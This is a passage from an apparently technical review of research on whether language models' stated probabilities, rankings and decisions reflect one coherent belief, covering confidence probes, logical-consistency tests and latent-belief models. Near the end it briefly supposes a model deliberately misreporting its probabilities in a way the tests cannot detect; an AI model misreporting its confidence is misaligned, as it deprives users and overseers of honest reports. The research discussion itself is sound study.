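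The stored signal contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activation from which the model produces the first word of its answer had no effect on the rating. However, the extra information did not make the ratings more accurate than the average token log-probability, which had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the ratings.

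#### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. A linear probe predicts a value from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered correctly over 50 attempts, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

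The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions). Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this shows only that the probes had little in common. A stronger test removed ten directions related to accuracy from the activations, and the probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power. The signals were not wholly independent, since their strongest correlation was 0.40.

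Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it. This conclusion calls for caution, first because they trained the accuracy probe on labelled results, so it may rely on information that the model never uses. The DeepMind study found that probes could predict confidence even from activations where interventions had no effect. Second, Miao and Ungar asked the models how confident they were of solving a problem without letting them solve it, whereas Gemma rated an answer it had already given. A model that predicts its success poorly may still judge a finished answer well.

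They then asked Qwen2.5-7B to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, all in one reply. For this test they found each direction by subtracting the average activation in low cases from the average in high cases. The cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. They attribute the drop to interference from reasoning, but they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

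Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they adjusted the activations until it was close to the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's calibration error fell from 35.1% to 3.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 36.0% to 10.7%. Stated confidence can therefore be controlled from inside the network, but the improvement in calibration depended on a probe trained with an answer key.

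#### Training a model to state its consistency

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to report its confidence better. Cacioli pre-registered the method and the criteria for success. Before training, the model gave nearly the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, little better than chance. A probe on its activations reached 0.805, so the activations held much more information about correctness than its stated confidence did.

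Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and turned the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned training used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it mistakes. After this training, AUROC on new questions fell to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low targets, so the model could do well in training by always outputting 95%.

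In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from a measure based on token probabilities. A control model trained with the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from the answer format alone. The trained model almost always stated one of two probabilities. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%. Its accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. The study used one small model and one training run, so the result needs replication.

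Despite the study's title, its targets measure how often the model answers correctly, not consistency alone. A model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would be perfectly consistent but would get a target of 5%. The training therefore taught the model to predict which questions it gets right, which is more useful than predicting consistency but requires an answer key.

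## Questions whose probabilities logic puts in order

Logic sometimes fixes the order of two probabilities, which lets a researcher check a model's numbers without an answer key or a ranking from the model. If being right about X guarantees being right about Y, then X can't be more probable than Y:

if X entails Y, then P(X) ≤ P(Y).

If one statement entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Matta and colleagues call this entailment monotonicity. For example, anyone who lives in Paris lives in France, so a model that gives a 60% chance that someone lives in Paris must give at least a 60% chance that they live in France. The conjunction rule from the Linda problem is a special case, because "A and B" entails B. Most of the experiments below take both probabilities from a single readout and compare their order with the order logic requires.

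### Two-hop questions

Matta and colleagues used questions that take two facts to answer. An invented example is "In which city was the director of *Northlight* born?" The first hop is to find the director, Jane Roe, and the second is to find where Roe was born. They measured the model's confidence on the full question, then on the second hop alone, with the director's name supplied. Confidence shouldn't be higher on the full question, because it also requires finding the director.

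They measured confidence with three estimators:

- **Verbal:** the model answers, and a follow-up message asks for the probability that the answer is correct.
- **Logit-based:** a new prompt shows the answer and asks whether it is correct. The confidence is the normalized token probability of "True" against "False".
- **Sampled agreement:** the model answers the question 16 times and groups the answers by meaning. The confidence in an answer is its group's share of the total.

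Monotonicity is one of seven tests called the C1 metrics. Two others also come from the laws of probability: the confidences in rival answers should sum to 1, and the confidence in the answer to a two-hop question should equal the product of the confidences in the answers to its hops. Two tests check whether rewording a question or an answer changes the confidence. The last two, calibration and AUROC, need an answer key. The table shows some results for Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model.

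| Test | Verbal | Logit-based | Sampled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity violations | 4.9% | – | 31.0% |
| Average error in the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Average error in the sum of rival answers | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

Verbal confidence does well on monotonicity mainly because of saturation. If the model states 1.0 for both questions, they tie, and a tie passes the test. Stating 1.0 throughout also passes the product rule, since 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0. Matta and colleagues used the highest confidence that any of a question's 16 answers received, so a single 1.0 was enough to give the question a confidence of 1.0. The test that sums the probabilities of rival answers is harder to pass by stating 1.0. These sums averaged about 6, but coherent probabilities could total at most 1.

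### Could noise produce the 31%?

Sampled agreement doesn't saturate in this way, but the share of 16 answers that match is a noisy estimate. If a model's true confidence is 0.7 on both questions, which monotonicity allows, the number of matching answers for each averages 11.2, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The two counts tie about 15% of the time, and the full question gets the higher count in half of the remaining cases. A coherent model would therefore appear to break the rule on 42% of such pairs. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

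| True confidence, full question | True confidence, second hop | Apparent violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 42% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 19% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 13% |

If half of the questions were like the first row and half like the second, the violation rate would be 31% without any incoherence.

Matta and colleagues argue that their violations aren't sampling noise, but they don't report the violation rate that a coherent model would produce on this test with the same sampling. When they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, calibration error fell from 0.436 to 0.339, but sensitivity to rewording rose from 0.438 to 0.508. More samples mean less noise, so the rise is evidence that rewording does change the model's answers. They didn't test monotonicity with different numbers of samples, so this isn't evidence about monotonicity.

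Some of the 31% may be real violations, but the figure doesn't establish that any are. Matta and colleagues describe many of the drops in confidence as substantial, and a count of the largest ones would help, because noise rarely produces drops that large. If the true confidence were 0.7 on both questions, noise would put the full question ahead by five or more of the 16 answers only about 4% of the time.

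Another way to measure noise is to run the same prompts again. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) did this for a different test, drawing a second answer to each of 200 prompts with a new random seed and pairing it with the original. Repeating the two-hop experiment could show whether answers to the same questions break the rule both times.

Matta and colleagues also report violation rates for five other models, ranging from 14% to 40%. The standard errors of these rates are 7 to 9 percentage points, which implies that each rate comes from only about 14 to 40 questions, too few to rank the models.

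The entailment also holds only if the model's answer to the full question depends on the correct first hop. Suppose a model wrongly believes John Doe directed *Northlight* and is sure that Doe was born in Lyon. When asked where the film's director was born, it might answer "Lyon" with 95% confidence. When asked where Jane Roe, the actual director, was born, it might have only 30% confidence in its best guess. This counts as a violation, but both numbers could come from one probability distribution, because the model is mistaken about who directed the film.

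### Ten questions about three labels

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the noise and used questions that are themselves logically related. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model.

The test had 160 items. In 100 of them, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it judged whether passages from a medical paper support a "yes", a "no" or no clear answer to a research question. Every question defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applied. For each label, the researchers asked three yes/no questions in separate requests:

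- Is it true that the label is this one? (Call the probability of "yes" s.)
- Is it true that the label is not this one? (n)
- Is it true that the label is one of the other two? (d)

They also asked once per item which label applied, and this gave a probability c for each label. The table shows how far, on average, the answers are from satisfying each rule that links them.

| Rule | Jev | Qwen, first-token probability |
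|---|---|---|
| s + n = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| s + d = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The three values of s sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| d equals the sum of s for the two labels it names | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| d = n | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| s = c | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Qwen also stated probabilities for the s and n questions. With these probabilities, its average error in the first rule was 0.122, less than half the error from its first-token probabilities.

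Li and colleagues put every question to Jev twice and used the difference between the two runs to estimate the noise in s + n:

noise floor = average of |(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2.

Dividing by √2 corrects for the noise in both runs. The result was 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's error of 0.064. Averaging the two runs reduced the error only to 0.063. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the noise floor was 0.006 on the 20 repeated items. Noise therefore explains little of either model's error.

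Extreme answers leave less room for error, but they don't explain the gap between the two models. On 253 pairs where the models gave similar values of s, Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. Some of the error may still come from sensitivity to wording, since the study used only one phrasing of each question.

#### Errors that depend on the readout

Qwen's first-token answers favoured "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For "entailment", the label for a sentence that follows from another, the average probability was 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it didn't. Qwen's stated probabilities favoured "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in only 10. These opposite errors on the same questions are hard to attribute to a single incoherent belief, which suggests that much of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are read out.

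The stated probabilities were also coarse, with about 70% at either 0.05 or 0.95. They broke the first rule by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev's, but those errors were much larger than Jev's.

#### Order within the ten questions

Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, or 0.380 per label instead of one third, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. This error doesn't have to affect the ranking, because raising all three probabilities equally keeps their order.

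The questions allow a direct test of order. If the label is "neutral", it isn't "contradiction", so "neutral" can't be more probable than "not contradiction". Each item allows twelve such checks. Jev broke the rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of them, and Qwen's first-token probabilities did so in 14.5%. Jev's answers to identical requests differed by 0.012 on average, so noise probably caused few of its violations. These rates are much lower than the 31% from the two-hop questions, but many of the checks are easy to pass, since a label with a probability of 5% is unlikely to be rated above a statement that should have 90%.

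Jev's probability for a label also differed by 0.091 on average between the yes/no and choice questions. Rescaling the three yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 didn't reduce the gap, which was then 0.096. Li and colleagues don't report how often the two formats gave different labels the highest probability, so we can't tell from the size of the gap how often the formats order the labels differently.

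### Broad and narrow labels

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, counted how often two routes to a decision led Jev to different labels. The study used 2,500 questions and requests from three standard datasets, each with broad categories divided into narrower labels. Jev first chose directly among all the narrow labels. In separate requests, it gave a probability for each broad category, and for each narrow label on the assumption that its category was right. Joy multiplied these to rebuild the probability of each label:

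rebuilt probability = P(category) × P(label, assuming that category).

The top-ranked label differs between the direct and rebuilt probabilities in 24–31% of cases, depending on the dataset. Only one label is correct, so at least one of the two top choices is wrong in each of these cases.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the order of the options, which Joy shuffled separately for each question. In a smaller test, reshuffling alone changed the direct choice in 6–20% of comparisons and the rebuilt choice in 14–19%. Repeating identical requests changed the direct choice in at most 2% of comparisons and the rebuilt choice in 3–8%.

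One question was "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" Jev gave "distance" a probability of 0.83 when choosing among all 50 narrow labels. It gave only 0.71 to the broad category "numeric". This breaks monotonicity, because every distance question in the scheme is also a numeric question.

Another case is less clearly a contradiction. For a request about an electricity bill, Jev gave the label "pay bill" a probability of 1.00 but gave zero to "banking", the category that contains this label in the dataset, and a higher probability to "utility". As with the director of *Northlight*, the supposed entailment depended on a fact missing from the question. The question about broad categories didn't list the labels in each one, so it didn't indicate that paying a bill counted as banking.

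A contradiction also doesn't show which method is more accurate. On the dataset with the bill request, Jev's accuracy was 91.0% when it chose directly and 68.1% when Joy rebuilt the probabilities. For Laya, a small open model, rebuilding raised accuracy from 23.1% to 44.4%.

### A sampling explanation from 2024

Researchers had already looked for patterns in incoherent probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England, such as whether it would be rainy and whether it would be cold. The others were mostly political and economic. They asked for the probabilities of single events and of combinations, then checked equations that should equal zero, such as

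P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The errors followed a pattern known from experiments with people. They were near zero on average when an equation added and subtracted the same number of probabilities. When the equation added one more than it subtracted, as here, the result was too high, and when it added two more, the error was about twice as large. The larger models made smaller errors.

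Zhu and Griffiths explained this with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a person has a coherent probability θ for an event but has to estimate it by imagining N cases and counting how often the event happens. The person then combines this count with a prior expectation that pulls the answer towards 50%. If β is the strength of that prior,

average answer = θ × N / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β).

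With N = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. An event with θ = 0.05 gets an average answer of 0.14, and one with θ = 0.95 gets 0.86. In the equation above, the parts that depend on θ cancel, leaving one extra 0.1. The theory also predicts that answers near 50% vary most when the question is repeated, and Zhu and Griffiths found this in the models.

Under this formula, a higher θ gives a higher average answer, so the average answers are always in the right order. Individual answers can still be in the wrong order, because the pull towards 50% narrows the gaps between the averages and a small number of imagined cases adds noise. A model could therefore break monotonicity in single answers while having a coherent underlying belief.

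Jev's results from 2026 only partly fit the formula. If b is the constant term, β / (N + 2β), the formula predicts that the probabilities of three exclusive labels will sum to 1 + b. Jev's total was 1.14, which implies that b is 0.14. The average probability that one of two labels applies should then be too low by b/3, or 0.047, and Jev's was too low by 0.043. The formula predicts the same error for "not this label", but Jev's average there was 0.007 too high. The formula also can't explain Qwen's first-token probabilities, which sum to 0.71, because it doesn't allow a total below 1.

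Zhu and Griffiths conjectured that training a model to predict the next word leads it to estimate probabilities in a similar way. Their derivation assumes that the probability a model states matches its underlying probability, so it can't be used to show that the two match.

### Rules that newer models follow and break

Leading models now rarely break the conjunction rule. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations in English by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule on 5% of items, and Mistral Large on 10%. The same five models did much worse on a dose-response test, in which a probability should only rise or only fall as some factor increases. They reversed the expected order in 28–33% of cases.

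As with the Linda problem, models may have learned to recognize questions that test the conjunction rule. The expected dose-response order also depends on how the world works, so a model that predicts a different effect could give a different order without being incoherent. Noise could also explain some reversals if the probabilities were close.

GPT-5 follows some rules of probability better than others. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* that the model's probabilities for an event and its negation summed almost exactly to 1. It still made some conjunction errors, but only of the milder kind, in which it rated "A and B" more probable than one of its parts but not the other. The human participants made several kinds of error.

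*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested the law of total probability, which connects the probability of A to its probability with and without some condition B:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B).

Because the right-hand side is a weighted average, P(A) must lie between the two conditional probabilities. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% if the wind changes and 30% if it doesn't can't coherently put the overall chance at 80%. Two leading models satisfied the equation to within about 2 percentage points on average, while other models made errors that persisted when the questions were reworded. Within every model, answers that broke the equation badly were two to five times as far from the truth as coherent answers. A researcher could therefore use the size of the violation to flag unreliable answers without an answer key.

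Models also mostly get the order right when they use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. *IDEA* found the correct order in 87.6% of its comparisons, counting ties as correct. These comparisons assume that each added factor makes the outcome more likely, which strict logic doesn't guarantee. The rate varied with the subject and model size. It was lowest for the smallest model on stock prices and highest for the largest model on everyday common sense.

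*IDEA* learns numerical values for the words from many such answers, and occasional mistakes had little effect on its decisions. Randomly replacing 10% of the words with a neighbouring one on the scale lowered accuracy on the five datasets by only 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, and replacing 30% lowered it by 5.5 to 7.9 points.

### The right order with misleading numbers

A model can rank every correct option above every wrong one and still give some of the correct options very low probabilities. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested this with Jev and two similar models, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The models chose from a list of options to identify the tools needed for a task, the passages that support an answer, or the articles of a human rights convention that a state had violated. Some lists had two or more correct options, but each model's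 probabilities for a list had to sum to 1.

Across the models and datasets, every correct option ranked above every wrong one in 52–85% of these lists. In 28–50% of those correctly ranked lists, at least one correct option had a probability below 1/n, which is what each of the n options would get from an even split.

For example, one question asked whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, with ten passages to choose from. The answer required two of them, one with each player's birth date. Jev gave 0.93 to Rubin's passage, 0.07 to Sharapova's and essentially nothing to the others. This order correctly puts the two useful passages ahead of the rest, but 0.07 makes Sharapova's look irrelevant. When Munot asked about each passage separately, the order was the same, but both probabilities were below one half, at 0.31 for Rubin's and 0.14 for Sharapova's.

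The probabilities in a list are low partly because the correct options compete with each other. When Munot removed the most probable correct option, the average probability of the next one rose from 0.11–0.19 to 0.53–0.71. A low probability in the full list therefore doesn't mean the model rates the option as wrong, but it is hard to select all the correct options using these probabilities. Even among the correctly ranked lists, the best single cut-off for each model and dataset selected exactly the right options only 64–78% of the time. These cut-offs were between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the example of 0.25 in TypeSafe's documentation.

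Competition can't justify all the differences, because some options must logically have equal probabilities. Munot gave the models lists containing five identical copies of one correct option, distinguished only by random labels. Each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest copies was 17–26 percentage points for Jev and 37–79 points for the other two models. Those two models ranked the first copy highest in 76–98% of their answers, so list position determined much of their ranking.

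## One inferred belief behind sixteen different answers

Researchers can learn more about a model's beliefs from many answers about the same event than from a conflict between two readouts. They can infer the belief that best explains some of the answers, then check whether it predicts the others. The prediction should fail if the answers have nothing in common. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a capable model's answers reflect a common belief.

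### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find the werewolves hidden among them, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

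Each model answered sixteen prompts about every case. One asked for a numeric probability. Two asked for a choice on a five-step scale, either from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these decisions came with no further guidance, and the other twelve used three framings:

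- **Threshold:** screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- **Bet:** win 4 points if the patient has the disease, and lose 1 point otherwise.
- **Costs:** missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.

These three versions call for the same decision from anyone who wants the best average result. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when

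p × r > (1 − p) × 1, or p > 1 / (r + 1).

With r = 4, the cut-off is 20%. The other values of r were 2, 9 and 19, which give cut-offs of 33.3%, 10% and 5%. A model that puts a patient's risk at 15% should answer yes in all three framings when the cut-off is 10% and no in all three when it is 20%.

### Inferring the belief

Smolin and Wilder give each case a latent belief z between 0 and 1 and treat each answer as a noisy report of it. They assume that the stated probability varies around an average of z. For decision j, they use

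log( P(yes) / P(no) ) = α(j) + β(j) × log( z / (1 − z) ), with β(j) > 0.

α(j) measures how readily the model answers yes to that question, and β(j) measures how strongly its decision depends on its belief. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, the model answers yes 16% of the time when z is 0.1, 50% when z is 0.2, and 88% when z is 0.4. A similar formula covers the five-step ratings.

Requiring β to be positive makes z resemble a belief, because a higher z then makes yes more likely on every question. If the model considers one patient more likely to be ill than another, it must also be more likely to screen that patient and to bet that they are ill. Without a limit like this, one number could reproduce any behaviour. For example, the digits of 0.1011 could record yes, no, yes and yes, and a rule for each question could read off the right digit.

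For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on most of the cases and kept a fifth, about 100, for testing. They inferred z for each test case from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions.

### How well it predicts the other answers

They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. For a yes-or-no decision, the index is the chance that a case where the model answered yes had a higher prediction than a case where it answered no, with ties counting as half.

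Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the capable models, so their predictions put 5–20% of pairs in the wrong order. The inferred belief explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker models scored much lower on both measures, and scores broadly rose with general capability.

Even a perfect measurement of the belief might not give a concordance of 1, because the models' answers were sampled with some randomness. Suppose a model says yes 80% of the time in half the cases and 20% of the time in the other half. Someone who knew which cases were which would get a concordance of only 0.80.

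Adding a second latent number for each case, or using a more flexible curve to link z to the answers, made almost no difference to the predictions. By contrast, several orderings often predicted the pairwise choices of Chawla and colleagues' models better than one did. But those models compared many different items, whereas here every question about a case concerned the same event.

A stricter test used one α and one β for all twelve decisions with a set cut-off. With the cut-off written as τ(j), the formula becomes

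log( P(yes) / P(no) ) = α + β × [ log( z / (1 − z) ) − log( τ(j) / (1 − τ(j)) ) ].

Smolin and Wilder fitted this on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three domains. The AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but predictions for the weaker models became significantly less accurate. An observer can therefore predict a strong model's decisions in a new setting, but has to learn how a weaker model decides on each kind of question.

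For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. The share recovered counts only concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if all the other answers predicted a decision with a concordance of 0.92 and the stated probability alone with 0.88, the share would be 0.38/0.42, or about 90%.

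High concordance could also arise because all sixteen answers concern the same patient. A model that calculated each answer separately but always gave weight to old age and high blood pressure would still rank patients similarly across its answers. *RankAlign*'s scores had the same problem, because two accurate measures could correlate even if they had nothing else in common.

### The same order on different scales

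The fitted formulas also show where each decision switches from no to yes. The model is equally likely to give either answer when

z = 1 / (1 + e^(α/β)),

which is 0.2 in the example with α = 2.77 and β = 2. If a model followed its instructions exactly, this value would match the cut-off in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder plotted the results for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to its instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

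The weaker models switched at different probabilities in different framings, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. For example, a model might screen patients above 20% but accept the matching bet only above 40%. It would then screen a patient at 30% but refuse to bet that the patient was ill. The two framings still imply the same order of patients, because screening and accepting the bet both become more likely as the risk rises.

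Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. They also point out that a reluctance to bet could be risk aversion rather than a mistake. As with GPT-5.5's prices for flights and hotel rooms, the answers agree on order but not on size.

### Does the belief belong to the model or the conversation?

All sixteen prompts told the model to reason before answering. The reasoning is sampled, so it differs each time, and a model might form a different belief about the same patient in each conversation.

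To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then added a request for a probability to each piece and collected five answers, which gave 750 probabilities per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

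Suppose a model's stated probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of the variance comes from differences in the reasoning. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 14 points (√200) if they follow separate reasoning, and 10 points (√100) if they follow the same reasoning.

In another experiment, the models answered all sixteen prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Smolin and Wilder predicted some of the answers from others that followed either the same piece of reasoning or a different one about the same case. Predictions were generally better with the same reasoning, sometimes substantially. Facts of the case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, can't explain this improvement because they were the same in both conditions. The written reasoning can explain it, because if it ends by calling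 a player highly suspicious, the later answers can all follow from that sentence without any hidden belief.

Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted each other better than chance. The belief therefore seems to come partly from the model and partly from the individual conversation. The experiment covered only two of the nine models, neither among the strongest, so the proportions may differ for the best ones.

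Two answers from separate conversations may therefore faithfully report different beliefs. Separate conversations stop a model from copying its own numbers, but a contradiction between its ranking and its probabilities counts against its coherence only if both describe the same belief. A researcher could have the model reason once and then branch into two conversations, one asking for the ranking and the other for the probabilities. Neither answer could copy the other, although both could repeat a conclusion from the shared reasoning. Alternatively, the researcher could repeat each question in many conversations and compare the averages.

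### When actions contradict stated confidence

An earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), found much less agreement between what models state and what they do. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how confident they were that future events would happen, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model market odds and $100 to bet. A model that gives an event 60% when the market gives it 45% should bet that it will happen.

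The models bet on the side their confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. Random betting would match their confidence half the time, so noise alone can't explain the GPT models' bets. The models' choices were also consistent, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the sides they chose when told to maximize their money and those they chose when told to maximize its logarithm, which favours smaller bets. Something stable other than the confidence Pal and colleagues had measured was guiding the bets.

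The models may have tended to back the likelier outcome. If a model gives 40% to an event that the market puts at 10%, it should bet on the event, even though the event probably won't happen. A model that always backed the likelier outcome would wrongly bet against it. Nearly all the models passed a warm-up test with a fair coin, but that test couldn't detect this habit, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

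Pal and colleagues also ran two tests in which each model could set its own threshold. In one, the model answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if it was unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the model could keep the answer or change it. Models were generally more likely to rely on answers they were more confident in, but the relationship was moderate, and in the search test it was absent for some combinations of model and readout. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent when challenged, while the Gemini models were no more consistent than the small open ones.

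Pal and colleagues found that calibration was a poor guide to consistency. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than token-based confidence (0.127 against 0.428) but also a lower average consistency score (0.361 against 0.472). Only token-based confidence was used in all three experiments, so the difference in average consistency may partly reflect which tests were harder.

Pal and colleagues suggest that the readouts do not all measure the same belief, which seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's results. Much of the conflict comes from how each study scores a decision. Smolin and Wilder's main test fits a separate α for each question, so a model that refuses most bets can still score well if it accepts the most promising ones. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best one for the model's confidence, so they count the same refusals as inconsistent. Their betting test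 is also sensitive to small errors when the model's confidence is close to the market odds, while concordance includes many pairs of patients with very different risks.

The two studies also have no models in common, and Smolin and Wilder's are mostly newer. They found that coherence rises with capability, so newer models should do better. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy of Pal and colleagues' models on the challenge test's questions and still wasn't among the most consistent. Scoring can't be the whole explanation either, because the search and challenge tests also allowed any threshold. But those tests also added something new to the conversation, such as a user's objection, and a model may reasonably change its belief in response.

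Research on when models decline to answer supports the idea that they have useful confidence but apply the wrong threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the penalties were high. Applying the best threshold to their stated confidences would have reduced their losses.

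Stated confidence can also predict a model's decision to answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026) found this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* by having four models without extended reasoning answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

### When a stated probability can't be the belief behind a decision

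Yamin and colleagues, whose study shares an author with Smolin and Wilder's, derived two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions. The conditions don't depend on the model's preferences, and they allow for some randomness in its choices.

The first condition, sufficiency, requires the decision to contain no information about the truth beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 45% of those 40 have the disease, compared with 20% of the other 60, the decisions violate sufficiency because they contain information about who is ill that the stated probabilities don't.

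The other condition is that decisions must shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Let q(a, p) be how often the model takes action a at stated probability p, and let d(a) be how much more valuable that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Then, for any p lower than p′,

Σ q(a, p) · d(a) ≤ Σ q(a, p′) · d(a).

Nobody knows the model's values d(a), so Yamin and colleagues searched for any set of values that satisfied the condition. They proved that a stated probability meets both conditions exactly when some near-rational decision maker who held that belief could have produced the same data.

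Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical datasets. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the test of exact sufficiency. To measure the size of the failures, they used the stated probability to predict whether each patient was ill, then added the model's decision as a second input and checked how much the error fell.

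| Model | Average fall in prediction error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

For the stronger models, the decisions added little on average. The models did better on the other condition, with decisions clearly moving in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violating it in only one, Llama on children with fever.

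The branching experiment suggests a reason for the sufficiency failures. Yamin and colleagues collected probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, where the model may have held slightly different beliefs. Two imperfect judgments of a patient usually predict illness better than one, so the decision could add information even if the model stated its belief exactly in each conversation. Rounding could have the same effect, since a model might write 30% for patients it puts at 28% and 32% but make different decisions about them.

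Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test using the belief they had inferred instead of a single stated probability. The average violation was below 5% for highly capable models, on a measure scaled to how common the outcome was. This version is easier to pass because they inferred the belief from all sixteen answers, including the decision being tested.

Passing both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions doesn't prove that a model holds the belief it states. If a model would pass by stating its real probabilities, it would also pass by stating half of each, because halving keeps their order and loses no information. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

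They also checked whether each model's probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. The models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model's stated probabilities can therefore guide decisions even when they break the laws of probability.

### Is a belief that predicts behaviour really a belief?

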